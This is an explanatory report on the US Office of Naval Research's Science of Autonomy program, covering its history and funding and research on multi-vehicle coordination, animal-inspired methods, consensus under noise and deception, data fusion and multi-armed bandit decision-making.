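# Multi-vehicle coordination, learning and bio-inspired methods in the US Navy's Science of Autonomy program

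## How the program began and what naval problems it set out to solve

Science of Autonomy is a research program of the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science and technology for the US Navy and Marine Corps. ONR created the program in 2009 and uses it to fund research, mainly at universities, on methods that let vehicles and other machines act without constant human direction. Much of the research is on how several vehicles can divide a task, agree on what they have detected, and keep operating when the sea, the radio link or the mission changes.

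A 1946 law set up the Office of Naval Research (ONR) "to plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" for the sake of naval power and national security. ONR (2026) describes its range as unusually wide for a military research body, running from the observation of basic principles to demonstrations in an operational setting. Defense budgets label basic research 6.1 and applied research 6.2, according to USC's *Guide to FY2019 Research Funding at the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2018). Basic research is the systematic study of fundamental phenomena with no specific application in mind. Science of Autonomy's basic research funding pays for new methods, and its "early applied" funding pays for work on whether those methods extend to naval problems.

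Some of the larger basic research grants come through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a competition for teams from several fields. The Navy, Army and Air Force research offices run it together, most recently under the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025). GrantExec, a site that summarizes funding notices, puts the typical award at about $1.5 million a year for five years, shared by five to seven faculty researchers. Proposals for applied work do not qualify, so it is fairer to judge a MURI team by what it adds to understanding than by whether it produces a vehicle that works at sea.

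Marc Steinberg has been the program officer from the start. He had previously spent 20 years in Navy laboratories, working on subjects including neural networks, aviation safety, and adaptive and reconfigurable flight control, according to Penn State's *Science of Autonomy*, a notice for a seminar he gave there. Much of the research predated the program's name. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists Science of Autonomy as a new budget entry for "on-going efforts that were not previously mentioned specifically", and every item under it begins with "continue".

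### A team searching a coast

In the Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012), a panel of engineers, scientists and retired officers described how the Navy planned to search for mines along a coast with Knifefish, an underwater vehicle then in development. Knifefish would map the seafloor with sonar, record anything that looked like a mine, and return to its ship, where people would use the data to decide which objects were mines. Inspecting or destroying them would take further trips. The panel outlined an alternative in which the vehicle identifies the mine itself and works with a second, armed vehicle to neutralize it. Large numbers of both could then search much faster.

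The alternative needs autonomy, a machine's ability to choose its actions toward a goal without step-by-step human control. The panel distinguished this from automation, in which a machine may follow a complicated script but someone outside it makes the decisions. By this definition, an ocean glider, a slow underwater vehicle that collects measurements for long periods, can count as fully autonomous even though its job is simple.

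Adding surface boats to a group of underwater vehicles makes it a heterogeneous team, one whose members differ in movement, sensing, communication or degree of autonomy. The boats can use radio and satellite positioning, which a submerged vehicle mostly cannot, but they see less of the seabed. A commander, human or machine, can collect data from every vehicle and assign each its next strip of seabed, but this works badly when messages from underwater arrive late or not at all. Under decentralized control, each vehicle instead decides for itself, using its own data and its neighbours' messages. If one underwater vehicle stops communicating, those nearby can divide its strip between them. Because no vehicle has all the information, however, two of them may cover the same strip, or both may skip it, each treating it as covered by the other.

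### The naval conditions, and the kind of method ONR asks for

The conditions that make such a search hard are close to the ones in the Office of Naval Research's *Science of Autonomy*, the program's own web page. Researchers must address problems with factors such as these:

- long deployments in waters that vary from place to place and hour to hour, with few staff and little communication
- the peculiarities of oceans and coasts, which a method should withstand, predict and if possible exploit
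- links that are slow, noisy, short-range and intermittent
- complex missions for vehicles that differ in mobility, sensors, communications and on-board autonomy
- users with a wide range of skill and experience, whose needs may change quickly and to whom the machine must be able to explain its capabilities

These conditions make one another worse. During a long deployment, the map and mission plan loaded at launch go out of date, and with a weak communications link, nobody ashore can reliably replace them. ONR therefore asks for methods suited to missions that continue after their starting assumptions no longer hold, including missions long enough for unforeseen failures to occur. It also funds research on how people and machines should divide roles and understand each other, and on how to verify that advanced autonomy is safe.

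The program does not pay for advanced platforms, sensors or communications hardware. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) says this is because the research should matter beyond one type of system. A rule for dividing a search area, for example, can be used on later boats as well as the one it was first written for. ONR's *Special Program Announcement for 2013* (2012) likewise asked for work on challenges common to air, sea, undersea and ground systems. Another reason is that ONR funds hardware elsewhere. *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Stack, 2019), a set of slides by ONR's portfolio manager for autonomy, listed separate investments in naval missions, existing platforms and novel vehicles, alongside Science of Autonomy as the broad basic research program.

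ONR also wants methods that are "mathematically rigorous and/or grounded in general scientific principles." It does not explain why, but one possible reason is that testing cannot cover every case. Ten vehicles that each choose among five actions have almost ten million joint choices at any moment, which is too many to test. A proof can cover them all if its assumptions hold. In the slides, Stack also asks for mathematical tools to design and predict group behavior. The phrase "general scientific principles" leaves room for methods drawn from biology. In *Biologically-inspired approaches for self-organization, adaptation, and collaboration of heterogeneous autonomous systems*, Steinberg (2011) saw biology as a possible way to handle surveillance problems that quickly grow too large for traditional optimization.

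ONR asks for "realistic assumptions on perception and communications". This matters because a theorem that requires every message to arrive is of little use for a team that often loses messages. Success in the laboratory also doesn't show that a method will work in naval conditions, so ONR sensibly gives the early applied line the job of finding out how far results from equations and simple laboratory experiments extend to naval distances, speeds, users and uncertainty.

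### Losses, jamming and deception

The program's page deals mostly with the difficulties of operating at sea, while two other documents from its early years focus on enemy threats. The first, *Autonomy and Unmanned Systems*, was part of ONR's strategic plan, and a library's web archive preserved it in February 2013. It describes the spread of cheap lethal weapons that threatened both individual troops and expensive ships and aircraft. ONR therefore wanted less expensive unmanned systems to supplement the manned ones. Under decentralized control, many such vehicles might form a force that "cannot be easily defeated just by killing individual platforms and sensors." The document's objectives cover four topics: collaboration between people and machines, perception and decision-making, distributed collaboration, and architectures. Science of Autonomy's entry in the 2010 budget covers the same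 four, which ties the program closely to this plan.

The Naval Research Advisory Committee's panel reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It started from the problem of anti-access and area denial, the use of missiles, submarines, mines and jamming to keep a fleet out of a region. The contested zone was growing while the number of American ships was not, and the panel thought unmanned vehicles were the only practical way to add capacity. These vehicles would need autonomy because communications would be unreliable or under attack, signals would take time to arrive, fighting would be fast, and one operator would have to command several vehicles.

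The panel was more cautious than ONR's strategic plan on two points. The plan presented unmanned systems as a way to do things that would otherwise cost too much or need impractical numbers of people. The panel warned that such systems do not necessarily reduce staffing, and recalled that the Air Force had been unprepared for the large crews its Predator drones required in wartime. It also expected adversaries to develop countermeasures, including false GPS signals and false commands, and was concerned that so little research money went to answering them. It argued that commanders would not rely on autonomous systems without new kinds of testing to build trust. The panel spent about four months on the study and spoke to more than 80 experts, including Steinberg. Its opinions were not official Navy policy, and its study, like the strategic plan, is evidence of what the Navy needed but does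 not show what any method could do.

In this literature, "robust" can mean able to withstand at least three kinds of problems. The first is noise and a changing environment, such as imprecise sonar readings and shifting currents. The second is the loss of vehicles or communication links. The third is deliberate deception, in which an enemy feeds the team false data or takes over one of its members.

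A team that can cope with losing a vehicle may still be misled by a false report from one. Suppose ten vehicles estimate the position of a mine along a line, each with an independent error of typically 10 metres, and then average their estimates. The typical error of the average is 10 divided by the square root of 10, or about 3.2 metres. If one vehicle sinks and the other nine average their estimates, the error rises only to about 3.3 metres. But if an enemy makes one vehicle report a position a kilometre off, the team's average moves by about 100 metres.

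ONR names the first of these problems on the program's page, where it asks for methods "robust to harsh and uncertain environments". It covers the second in less detail, asking for a "survivable" organization of vehicles and for methods that cope with intermittent links. The explicit description of an enemy destroying platforms one by one comes from the strategic plan, and the emphasis on communications under attack comes from the advisory panel. Water and distance can also interrupt links, but an enemy can choose the worst moment to do so, so tolerance of random dropouts is only partial evidence of tolerance to jamming.

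The program's current page does not mention deception or adversaries. The Office of Naval Research (2018) issued a call on artificial intelligence for the naval domain that drew on several existing programs. According to the text in Intelligence Community News' *ONR announces new research program, funding opportunity*, Science of Autonomy then included understanding the intent and actions of "human team members, adversaries, and bystanders." Understanding an adversary's intent is a different problem from withstanding false data. The strategic plan did list "recognizing deception" as an objective, but for ONR's autonomy work as a whole. Stack's 2019 slides include adversarial environments among general naval needs and in the goal for platform autonomy, and cybersecurity under another applied heading, but neither is on the slide for Science of Autonomy. It is therefore reasonable to expect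 the program's methods to handle noise and change, and to ask how they handle losses, but each method needs separate evidence that it can resist deception.

### Money, grants and credit

Public budget documents confirm that the program exists and describe its topics, but they do not give its cost. In the 2010 exhibit, the Navy requested $56.5 million for fiscal 2011 under "Air, Ground and Sea Vehicles", a heading that also covers ship hulls, jet noise and batteries. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) also gives only the combined figure, which rises from $57.3 million in fiscal 2012 to $71.7 million in 2013. The Navy attributes that increase to a separate new entry, not to autonomy research. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* puts the fiscal 2026 request for the Navy's entire basic research line of that name at $511.2 million. It is impossible to calculate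 Science of Autonomy's share from these figures, which also exclude its early applied work.

The record of grants is also incomplete. The 2013 announcement named five areas for new basic research, including fast decisions with limited data and "Integrated Autonomy for Long Duration Operations". One copy, from December 2012, is labeled "Cancellation". The Office of Naval Research (ONR)'s *Special Notices* lists a call with the same number published on January 9, 2013, with full proposals due by March 18, so the cancellation was probably a postponement. Both documents describe research ONR wanted to fund, but neither names a grant recipient or an amount.

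Other parts of the Office of Naval Research (ONR) fund neighbouring work, so it is easy to credit the Science of Autonomy program with too much. ONR's *Naval Cybernetics*, under Michael Qin, also covers decentralized collaboration among machines. Thomas McKenna is the contact for ONR's *Human Interaction with Autonomous Systems* and also manages a separate program in bio-inspired autonomous systems. An ONR grant number on a paper about robot swarms could therefore have come from any of several programs. Without a grant acknowledgement that points to Science of Autonomy, an official page, or the name of its program officer, a project can safely be described only as ONR-funded.

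## Animal groups as models for teams of vehicles, from 2008

A vehicle inspecting 10 sites can visit them in about 3.6 million orders. With 20 sites, there are about 2.4 billion billion. Good planning software doesn't try every order, but it also has to divide the sites among several vehicles and replan when one breaks down. Steinberg's 2011 survey turned to biology because the problem grows so quickly. A fish in a school reacts to the few fish near it, so its task stays about the same size however large the school becomes. However, a local rule usually doesn't guarantee that the group as a whole will do well.

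The survey drew on two kinds of animal group. Fish schools, bird flocks and insect swarms inspired methods in which many simple individuals react to their surroundings. For covering large, complex areas, Steinberg turned to mammals and birds that cooperate in groups of tens and have the mental abilities to form teams and coalitions. A hundred identical drifting sensors would be a swarm, whereas two boats relaying messages for four underwater vehicles would be a team because the members have different jobs. Losing two sensors would leave a small gap in the swarm's coverage, but losing both boats would leave the team without a relay.

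### Lions, wolves and ants in the HUNT project

Before Science of Autonomy existed, ONR was already funding research on teams with roles through a project called HUNT (Heterogeneous Unmanned Networked Teams). Arizona Board of Regents' *HUNT* dates Arizona State University's part from May 1, 2008 to the end of 2014. Penn Almanac's *$7.5 Million Grant for Penn Engineering to Develop Cooperation Principles* describes a five-year MURI award led by George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania. The other universities were Georgia Tech, Berkeley, Arizona State, Washington, Michigan Tech, Yale and MIT. HUNT's papers credit ONR and the MURI grant, not Science of Autonomy, so this report describes the project only as ONR-funded.

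An earlier project, SWARMS, studied large numbers of simple animals. HUNT moved to smaller groups in which each animal has its own position and job, according to ASU News' *Engineers seek out bio-inspired solutions*. It also paired biologists with engineers. Georgia Tech's computer vision researchers worked on software to track lions in films of hunts, which would save an ecologist months of watching footage. Magnus Egerstedt, a roboticist there, worked with Lori Marino, an expert on porpoise teamwork, to study how porpoises encircle prey. Stephen Pratt, an ant biologist at Arizona State, joined Vijay Kumar of Penn to study how ants carry food together.

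The pairing changed the wolf research most. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech had assumed that a pack coordinates its hunt, until the wildlife ecologist Dan MacNulty told them it did not. "They are all individual, greedy agents," Arkin said in Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine's *Arkin Studies Animals to Build Smarter Robots* (2014). Madden, Arkin and MacNulty drew on more than 2,000 hours of observation in Yellowstone National Park, which showed no planned strategy and little or no noticeable communication. One wolf might kill an elk and start eating while the others were still chasing the herd. A wolf probably joins another's chase because the chase suggests the elk is weak.

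They built this into a controller with five states: searching, approaching, attacking a group, attacking an individual, and capturing. A simulated wolf moves between states with probabilities taken from the field data. For example, a real wolf attacking a group of elk went on to attack an individual 51% of the time and went back to searching 24% of the time. The simulated wolves don't send each other messages, so radio jamming would have little effect on vehicles that used this controller. But the evidence is thin, because the tests were simulations with 20 runs per scenario and at most two wolves and three elk.

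*Sustainable Group Sizes for Multi-Agent Search-and-Patrol Teams* (Haque, Egerstedt and Martin, 2010) modelled a lion pride's territory as a circle in which lionesses hunt while males guard the edge. In the model, a pride is sustainable if the lionesses can catch enough food for everyone and there are enough males to guard the boundary. With field data on zebra and hunting, the model mostly produced prides of one to three males and two to nine females, close to the sizes of real prides. It was intended for teams of surveillance drones with armed escorts. For one choice of settings, a team of six searchers and three guards gave the strongest patrol.

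That ratio is a poor guide for drones. It follows from the assumptions that each male consorts with two females and that every surplus male starts a fight, which takes two males off patrol. Drones do not compete for mates, so a fourth guard would strengthen the patrol.

*Geometric Foraging Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems Based on Biological Models* (Haque, Rahmani and Egerstedt, 2010) described a companion model in which a curved line of 21 simulated predators moved through a cloud of prey, with mine clearing as one possible use. Lions share a kill, so their best curve was the one that caught the most prey in total. Dolphins eat only what they catch, so their best curve was the one that gave the worst-fed dolphin the most prey. The lions' U-shaped front appeared in three of the six set-ups, but the straight line in which dolphins charge did not appear in any.

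HUNT got firmer evidence from ants, because researchers could run experiments on them. In *Study of group food retrieval by ants*, Berman, Lindsey and colleagues (2010) had desert ants drag elastic structures of known stiffness and calculated the ants' forces from how far the structures bent. In *Cooperative transport by the ant Novomessor cockerelli*, Buffin and Pratt (2016) compared groups of the same species with single ants. At 16 colonies near Phoenix, they filmed ants hauling a 2.4-gram weight, a coin and foam disk rubbed with dried fig, 40 cm across a level platform. Groups averaged eight ants, or 0.3 grams per ant, the same load that single ants from three other colonies hauled.

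The single ants were about twice as fast as the groups, with a median speed of 5.3 mm per second against 2.5. Eight ants would have delivered the same weight sooner by carrying it in eight separate pieces. Buffin and Pratt think the ants cooperate anyway because it gets large food away from competitors quickly. The groups coped well with losing members. During a typical trip of 4.9 minutes, ants let go about 60 times and others took hold about 63 times, and the load kept moving at a fairly steady speed. This depended on a nest full of replacements close by, which a small team of vehicles far from port would not have.

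In *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport* (2018), Buffin, Sasaki and Pratt studied why ants move loads more slowly in groups. They built a small sled with one to four threads so that every ant pulled from the front. Single ants averaged 7.1 mm per second and groups of four still averaged only 3.5, so awkward positions around the load could not be the main cause. In simulation, groups of four that moved at the speed of their slowest member averaged 3.6 mm per second, almost the same as the observed speed.

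Wilson, Buffin and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-robot replication of ant collective towing behaviours*, reproduced this with two to four wheeled robots whose top speeds ranged from 4 to 12 cm per second. The robots exchanged no messages. Each sensed how the load was turning and learned by trial and error whether to speed up or slow down. In ten trials for each team size, the teams settled at about 4 cm per second, the top speed of the slowest robot. So robots with different abilities can coordinate through the load alone, at least on a flat floor when they all know the direction of travel. Under the same rule, however, a robot that broke down while still attached would hold back the rest.

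The choice of species also matters. Weaver ants pull harder per ant as their teams grow, according to Scientific American's account of research by Chris Reid and colleagues. An engineer would conclude the opposite from the desert ants.

### How a group agrees when its data are noisy

Vehicles that are not tied to the same load need another way to coordinate. One is consensus, in which they reach a common value, such as a heading, by repeatedly adjusting toward their neighbours' values. Suppose four vehicles in a ring have headings of 10, 12, 14 and 20 degrees, and each can communicate with the vehicles on either side. At every step, each vehicle subtracts its own heading from each neighbour's, adds the two differences, and turns by a quarter of the total. The first vehicle's neighbours are 2 and 10 degrees above it, so it turns by 3 degrees, to 13. After one step the headings are 13, 12,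 15 and 16. After two they are 13.5, 13, 14.5 and 15. The headings approach 14, the average of the starting headings, although no vehicle calculates that average.

In practice, currents and sensor errors keep pushing the headings apart, so they never match exactly. How closely they match depends on which vehicles are linked. Engineers record the links in a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has a row and a column for each vehicle. Each diagonal entry is the number of links that vehicle has. Every other entry is −1 if the vehicles for its row and column are linked and 0 if they are not. The rows for the ring are (2, −1, 0, −1), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (−1, 0, −1, 2).

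The eigenvalues of this matrix, written λ, are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement shrink. If the headings around the ring alternate between too high and too low, both neighbors correct each vehicle strongly, and the pattern shrinks at rate 4. If only two opposite vehicles disagree, it shrinks at rate 2. One eigenvalue is always 0, because there is nothing to correct when all the vehicles have the same heading.

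If independent random noise of unit strength continuously disturbs every vehicle, it adds variance to each pattern at a rate of 1, while the corrections remove it at 2λ times the current variance. These rates are equal when the variance is 1/(2λ). The total variance around the group's average is the sum of 1/(2λ) over the nonzero eigenvalues, which for the ring is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.625.

| Four vehicles | Links | Nonzero eigenvalues | Total variance | Total variance after losing one vehicle |
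|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Ring | 4 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Star | 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 1.125 | 0.667 if an outer vehicle, no limit if the centre |
| Line | 3 | 0.586, 2, 3.414 | 1.25 | 0.667 if an end vehicle, no limit if an inner one |

A ring of four vehicles becomes a line of three if it loses any one of them. Its variance per vehicle rises from 0.156 to 0.222, so the group agrees less closely but stays connected. A star can lose an outer vehicle just as safely, but if it loses the central one, the other three have no links and noise drives their headings further and further apart. The ring avoids this with only one more link than the star.

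These figures measure only how closely the vehicles agree. Noise also shifts the group's average, which consensus cannot correct, so four vehicles can agree closely on a heading that has drifted well away from the right one.

### Why starlings follow about seven neighbours

More links mean closer agreement, but each link takes attention or energy. Starlings face the same trade-off, and earlier research had found that each bird in a large flock responds to about seven of its nearest neighbours. In *Starling Flock Networks Manage Uncertainty in Consensus at Low Cost*, Young, Scardovi and colleagues (2013) set out to explain why the number is about seven. They used the three-dimensional positions of birds in 394 snapshots of 12 flocks of 440 to 2,600 birds. They linked each bird to its nearest neighbours, varying the number of neighbours from 1 to 11, and calculated how far noise would push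 the flock out of agreement in each case.

The calculation resembles the one for four vehicles, except that links can run one way and each bird's weights add up to 1. To measure robustness to noise, Young and colleagues divided the number of birds by the total variance and took the square root. They then divided the result by the number of neighbours. On this per-neighbour measure, the four-vehicle ring scores 0.89 and the fully linked group 0.63. The third neighbour improves agreement, but not by enough to offset dividing by three instead of two.

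In the starling data, linking each bird to one or two neighbours never connected the whole flock, while linking it to five almost always did. Robustness per neighbour peaked at between five and nine neighbours in individual flocks, and at six or seven on average. The best number depended on the flock's shape, with thinner flocks tending to need more neighbours, but not on how many birds were in the flock. An ONR grant to Young and Naomi Leonard, an engineer at Princeton, helped pay for the study, together with Air Force, Army, National Science Foundation, European and Canadian funding. The funding statement does not mention Science of Autonomy, so this study too can be tied to ONR but not to the program.

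The study does not show that underwater vehicles should follow seven neighbours, because the peak depends on the assumption that each extra neighbour adds the same burden for a bird. The burden is different underwater, where one acoustic broadcast can reach every vehicle in range, but vehicles that transmit at the same time can drown each other out. The study also used fixed snapshots and random noise, with no delayed or missing messages. The peak was in how closely the birds agree, and speed of agreement per neighbour showed no such peak, so a team that has to turn quickly might do better with more links.

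The flocks were also under no apparent threat. For *A mechanistic understanding of collective escape in starling flocks*, researchers filmed starlings as a remotely controlled robotic falcon attacked them, and found that several escape patterns often appeared in one flock at the same time. A measure based on agreement would count some of these differences as failure, even if they help the birds survive.

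### When one member of the group lies

Consensus copes well with noise and, with the right links, with losses, but very badly with deception. If an enemy controls the fourth vehicle in the earlier ring example and keeps its heading fixed at 90 degrees, its two neighbours turn toward it and the vehicle opposite follows them. No other vehicle holds a fixed heading to counteract this, so after 30 steps the other three vehicles are all within a degree of 90. One false report in a single average of ten has only a tenth of the influence, but when the averaging is repeated, one vehicle that never changes its value eventually determines the value for the whole group.

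The same property can be useful because it lets an operator steer a whole team by controlling one vehicle. But under the basic rule, the other vehicles cannot distinguish a leader from an impostor.

HUNT studied deception from the deceiver's side. Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine reported that Arkin simulated birds that gather to drive off a predator and found that, under some conditions, a weak bird benefits from joining in and feigning strength. A robot that is low on power or out of ammunition might do the same. This work does not help a team recognize a false message from one of its own members.

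One defence is for each vehicle to ignore extreme values. To protect against a single liar, a vehicle discards the highest of its neighbours' values above its own and the lowest of those below it, then adjusts toward the rest. Suppose all four vehicles are linked, the honest ones start at 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and the liar stays at 90. All three honest vehicles discard the 90. After one step they are at 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5, and they eventually agree on a heading within their original range.

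In the ring, the same rule fails in a different way. The liar no longer controls the others, but they cannot agree. The vehicle at 12 has neighbours at 10 and 14, and the vehicle at 14 has neighbours at 12 and 90. Each discards both neighbours' values and stays where it is. Only the vehicle at 10 moves, toward 12, and the group gets stuck at 12, 12 and 14.

The rule therefore needs a well-connected network. To withstand one liar that sends everyone the same value, the network must meet a condition for any two separate groups of vehicles within it. Either every vehicle in one of the groups has at least two neighbours outside its own group, or at least two vehicles across both groups do. The ring fails because it can be divided into two adjacent pairs, in which each vehicle has only one neighbour outside its pair. The fully linked group passes, but it needs six links where the ring needs four,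 and links are scarce at sea. An enemy who jams some of them may be able to break the protection without deceiving any vehicle.

The rule also requires someone to decide in advance how many vehicles sending false readings to guard against. It discards genuine but unusual readings, and false readings within the range of the genuine ones can still shift the result slightly. Neither the starling model nor the HUNT work described above uses the rule, so neither is evidence that ONR's animal-inspired methods resist deception.

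*Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) continues research on local rules for marine robots with a two-layer model. Each robot uses a census, a weighted count of its neighbours' inputs, to decide how to divide into teams. It chooses its next action by optimization, balancing several objectives of its own. This is a sensible answer to the problem Steinberg described, because each robot optimizes only its own actions and leaves the group decision to a local rule. A single false input can add no more than its own weight to one count, though that may be enough to change a close decision.

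## Deciding as a team with uncertain data and weak communications, from 2010

Vehicles that agree on a heading still have to decide where to go, usually before they have enough data to be sure. A vehicle hunting for mines can keep working a stretch of seabed where it has already found some (exploitation) or sample a stretch that nobody has looked at (exploration). The Office of Naval Research asks Science of Autonomy researchers for methods that make this choice without an operator and reach "fast, satisficing decisions with limited information." Satisficing means taking an option that is good enough instead of waiting for the best one. While a vehicle at sea waits, its battery drains, the target may move, and the message it needs may never arrive.

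### ANTIDOTE and searching without a steady link

In March 2010, the University of Southern California (USC) announced a five-year, $7.5 million MURI award from ONR for ANTIDOTE (Adaptive Networks for Threat and Intrusion Detection Or Termination). Gaurav Sukhatme, a USC specialist in underwater robots and robot networks, led the project with partners at Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. USC Viterbi's *Working Out the Chain of Command for Robots and Humans* (2010) describes how teams of people, robots and unattended sensors would respond to scenarios such as an enemy boat about to cross a protected border or a tanker dodging obstacles in a port. The announcement credits ONR but doesn't mention Science of Autonomy.

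Existing systems for such jobs followed scripts and left the decisions to a central controller. Sukhatme gave the example of a robot that discovers a land mine. Either the robot could leave the team, send a picture to a person and hand over control, or the team could deal with the mine with nobody "at the joystick". The researchers expected unreliable communication, a changing environment and teammates with different strengths, such as a slow robot with a good camera. They also allowed for an adversary whose behavior was unknown or unpredictable, which is a different problem from deception.

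USC Viterbi also described a team that had to stay within communications range. Sukhatme and colleagues at USC and Carnegie Mellon soon developed a search method without that requirement. *Distributed Coordination and Data Fusion for Underwater Search* (Hollinger, Yerramalli and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which each vehicle plans with whatever information has reached it. Vehicles may lose touch for long periods, and they merge their estimates of the target's position when they regain contact. The method probably came out of ANTIDOTE, judging by the people, the dates and the problem, but no funding statement confirms this.

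When vehicles merge their estimates, they can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose one vehicle's sonar makes it twice as likely that the target is in the east of a harbor as in the west, and a second vehicle has no evidence either way. If they meet and multiply their odds, both get 2 to 1. If they meet three more times with no new data and multiply again each time, the odds rise to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, which is near certainty based on one weak sonar reading.

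Hollinger and colleagues designed their merging rules to avoid this overcounting, so that combining data can't make the search worse. A common cautious rule takes the square root of each vehicle's odds before multiplying them. In the example, both vehicles hold odds of about 1.4 to 1 after the first meeting and stay there however often they meet. However, the rule understates real evidence, since the correct odds here are 2 to 1. If the two vehicles had each found 2-to-1 evidence independently, the correct odds would be 4 to 1, but the rule would give only 2 to 1.

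The researchers tested their method in simulated open water and a simulated harbor, using a model of underwater sound to set the chance that a message gets from one place to another. In 2011, it did significantly better than earlier methods that keep the vehicles connected all the time, which makes sense because vehicles that must stay in range can't spread out. The later journal version, *Distributed Data Fusion for Multirobot Search* (Hollinger, Yerramalli and colleagues, 2015), reported performance competitive with full communication. The results are good evidence on natural link failures, but they come only from simulation and don't cover jamming.

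### A rule for when to explore

Many naval tasks involve choosing repeatedly among the same few options. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each option, or "arm", gives a random reward with an unknown average, and the player can try only one at a time. For a vehicle, the arms might be search zones, and the reward might be a score between 0 and 1 for how useful each visit was.

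Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *On Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits*, built on a popular rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. After trying every option once, the vehicle always chooses the option with the largest value of

m + √(2 ln t / n)

Here m is the average reward from that option so far, n is the number of samples of it, t is the total number of samples across all options, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term favors options with high average rewards. The second is a bonus for options with few samples. It shrinks as n grows, and it rises slowly for any option the vehicle is not sampling, because t keeps increasing.

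The size of the bonus comes from a standard result on averages. With n independent samples between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average falls short of the true average by more than c is at most e^(−2nc²). If c equals the bonus, this chance is at most 1/t⁴. After 68 samples that is about one in 21 million, so the score almost always overestimates the option's true average.

Suppose a vehicle has taken 60 samples in zone A, averaging 0.6, and 8 in zone B, averaging 0.5. With t = 68, A scores 0.6 + 0.38 = 0.98 and B scores 0.5 + 1.03 = 1.53. The vehicle goes to B despite its lower average, because eight samples are too few to rule it out. Suppose a teammate then sends 40 more samples from B, also averaging 0.5. With t = 108 and 48 samples from B, A scores about 1.00 and B about 0.94, so the vehicle stays in A.

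If the link fails and that message never arrives, the vehicle has to rely on its own samples. Assuming that further samples match the averages so far, it visits B another 31 times before A's score overtakes B's. Each visit gives up 0.1 of reward, so losing the message reduces the total reward by about 3.1, roughly what five visits to A would bring in. The loss comes from repeating work that its teammate had already finished, not from an error by the vehicle.

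This loss, called regret, is the expected reward from always choosing the best option minus the expected reward from the choices actually made. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that under any method, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices made, and the rule above achieves that rate. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand choices and a million.

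### How the network affects regret

For a team, the best case is a central computer that sees every vehicle's data. If the rewards have bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, and an inferior option is worse than the best by Δ, the team must sample the inferior option about (2σ²/Δ²) ln T times in total over a long mission of T rounds. This total doesn't depend on the number of vehicles, so ten vehicles that share everything need to sample the inferior option about as many times between them as one vehicle would alone, while ten that share nothing need ten times as many samples.

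Landgren, Srivastava and Naomi Leonard, a co-author of the starling study, tried to get near the best case without a central computer. Each vehicle keeps two numbers for every option, the total reward and the number of samples. At each step it adds its new result, then moves both numbers toward its neighbours' by consensus. If one of four vehicles samples a zone once and gets 0.8, it starts with a total of 0.8 and a count of 1. Repeated averaging leaves every vehicle with 0.2 and 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives the average reward, 0.8, and multiplying the second by four gives the team's sample count, 1. For ten zones, each vehicle sends only twenty numbers per step, which suits a slow link.

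The 2015 version required each vehicle to know something about the shape of the whole network, but the later method of Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard, in *Distributed Cooperative Decision Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* (2020), requires only the number of vehicles. They proved that, in the long run, the team samples each inferior option at most about four times as often as the theoretical minimum for a central computer. The network's shape affects only a part of the bound that doesn't grow with time, so it matters most on shorter missions.

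At sea, even the team size used in the calculations can be wrong. If one of four vehicles sinks and the other three still calculate for a team of four, they overestimate how much data they share, and their exploration bonus is eventually about 13% too small.

A vehicle's position in the network makes a large difference to how well it does. Landgren and colleagues simulated four agents choosing among ten options and predicted their ranking from the network alone. The ranking held over 500 runs, and the worst-placed agent did considerably worse than the rest. In the 2020 simulations, the agent at the centre of a five-agent star had less regret than any agent in a fully linked group, even though the star did poorly as a group. The four outer agents did most of the exploring, and the central one benefited. A naval team shares one mission, so it should be judged by the group's result, which makes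 the star a bad choice. The star also concentrates the benefit in the central vehicle, and losing that vehicle would cut off all the others.

Counting links doesn't always identify the best-placed vehicle. In one example from Landgren and colleagues, three agents had the same number of neighbours, but one did better than the other two. The researchers' index predicted this correctly, though it sometimes failed when the options were far apart in value. In simulations with 100 agents on random networks, the group performed better as the links became denser.

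They also studied a harsher setting in which two agents that choose the same option get nothing, as when two vehicles transmit on the same channel. Each agent has a rank fixed in advance: the first aims for the best option, the second for the second best, and so on. This keeps agents from choosing the same option, but if the first-ranked vehicle sinks, the others keep to their own ranks and none deliberately uses the best option until someone reassigns the ranks.

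### What people bring to the choice

People face the same trade-off when they choose between a familiar dish and a new one at a restaurant, and they often choose well with little calculation. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013) model this behavior mathematically in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*. Their algorithm starts with a prior, which describes how much reward the chooser expects from each option and how confident they are in those expectations. It updates the prior beliefs after each result and picks the option with the highest plausible reward. A second version adds randomness, since people don't always pick the option they rate highest.

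The researchers ran an experiment in which people chose among options laid out in space. Performance tended to fall into a few categories, which the randomized algorithm could reproduce with changes to a few settings. Developers might fit the algorithm to a trained operator and load the operator's knowledge of an area into a vehicle. They might also use it to find weaknesses in the operator's strategy.

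Good priors led to less regret than starting with no knowledge, but bad priors could lead to much more. Suppose an operator's belief about a zone counts as 40 samples averaging 0.3, but the zone's true value is 0.7. After 20 real samples, the vehicle's estimate is still only 0.43, so it may well leave for a worse zone. A confident prior is risky on a long mission because the starting information goes out of date.

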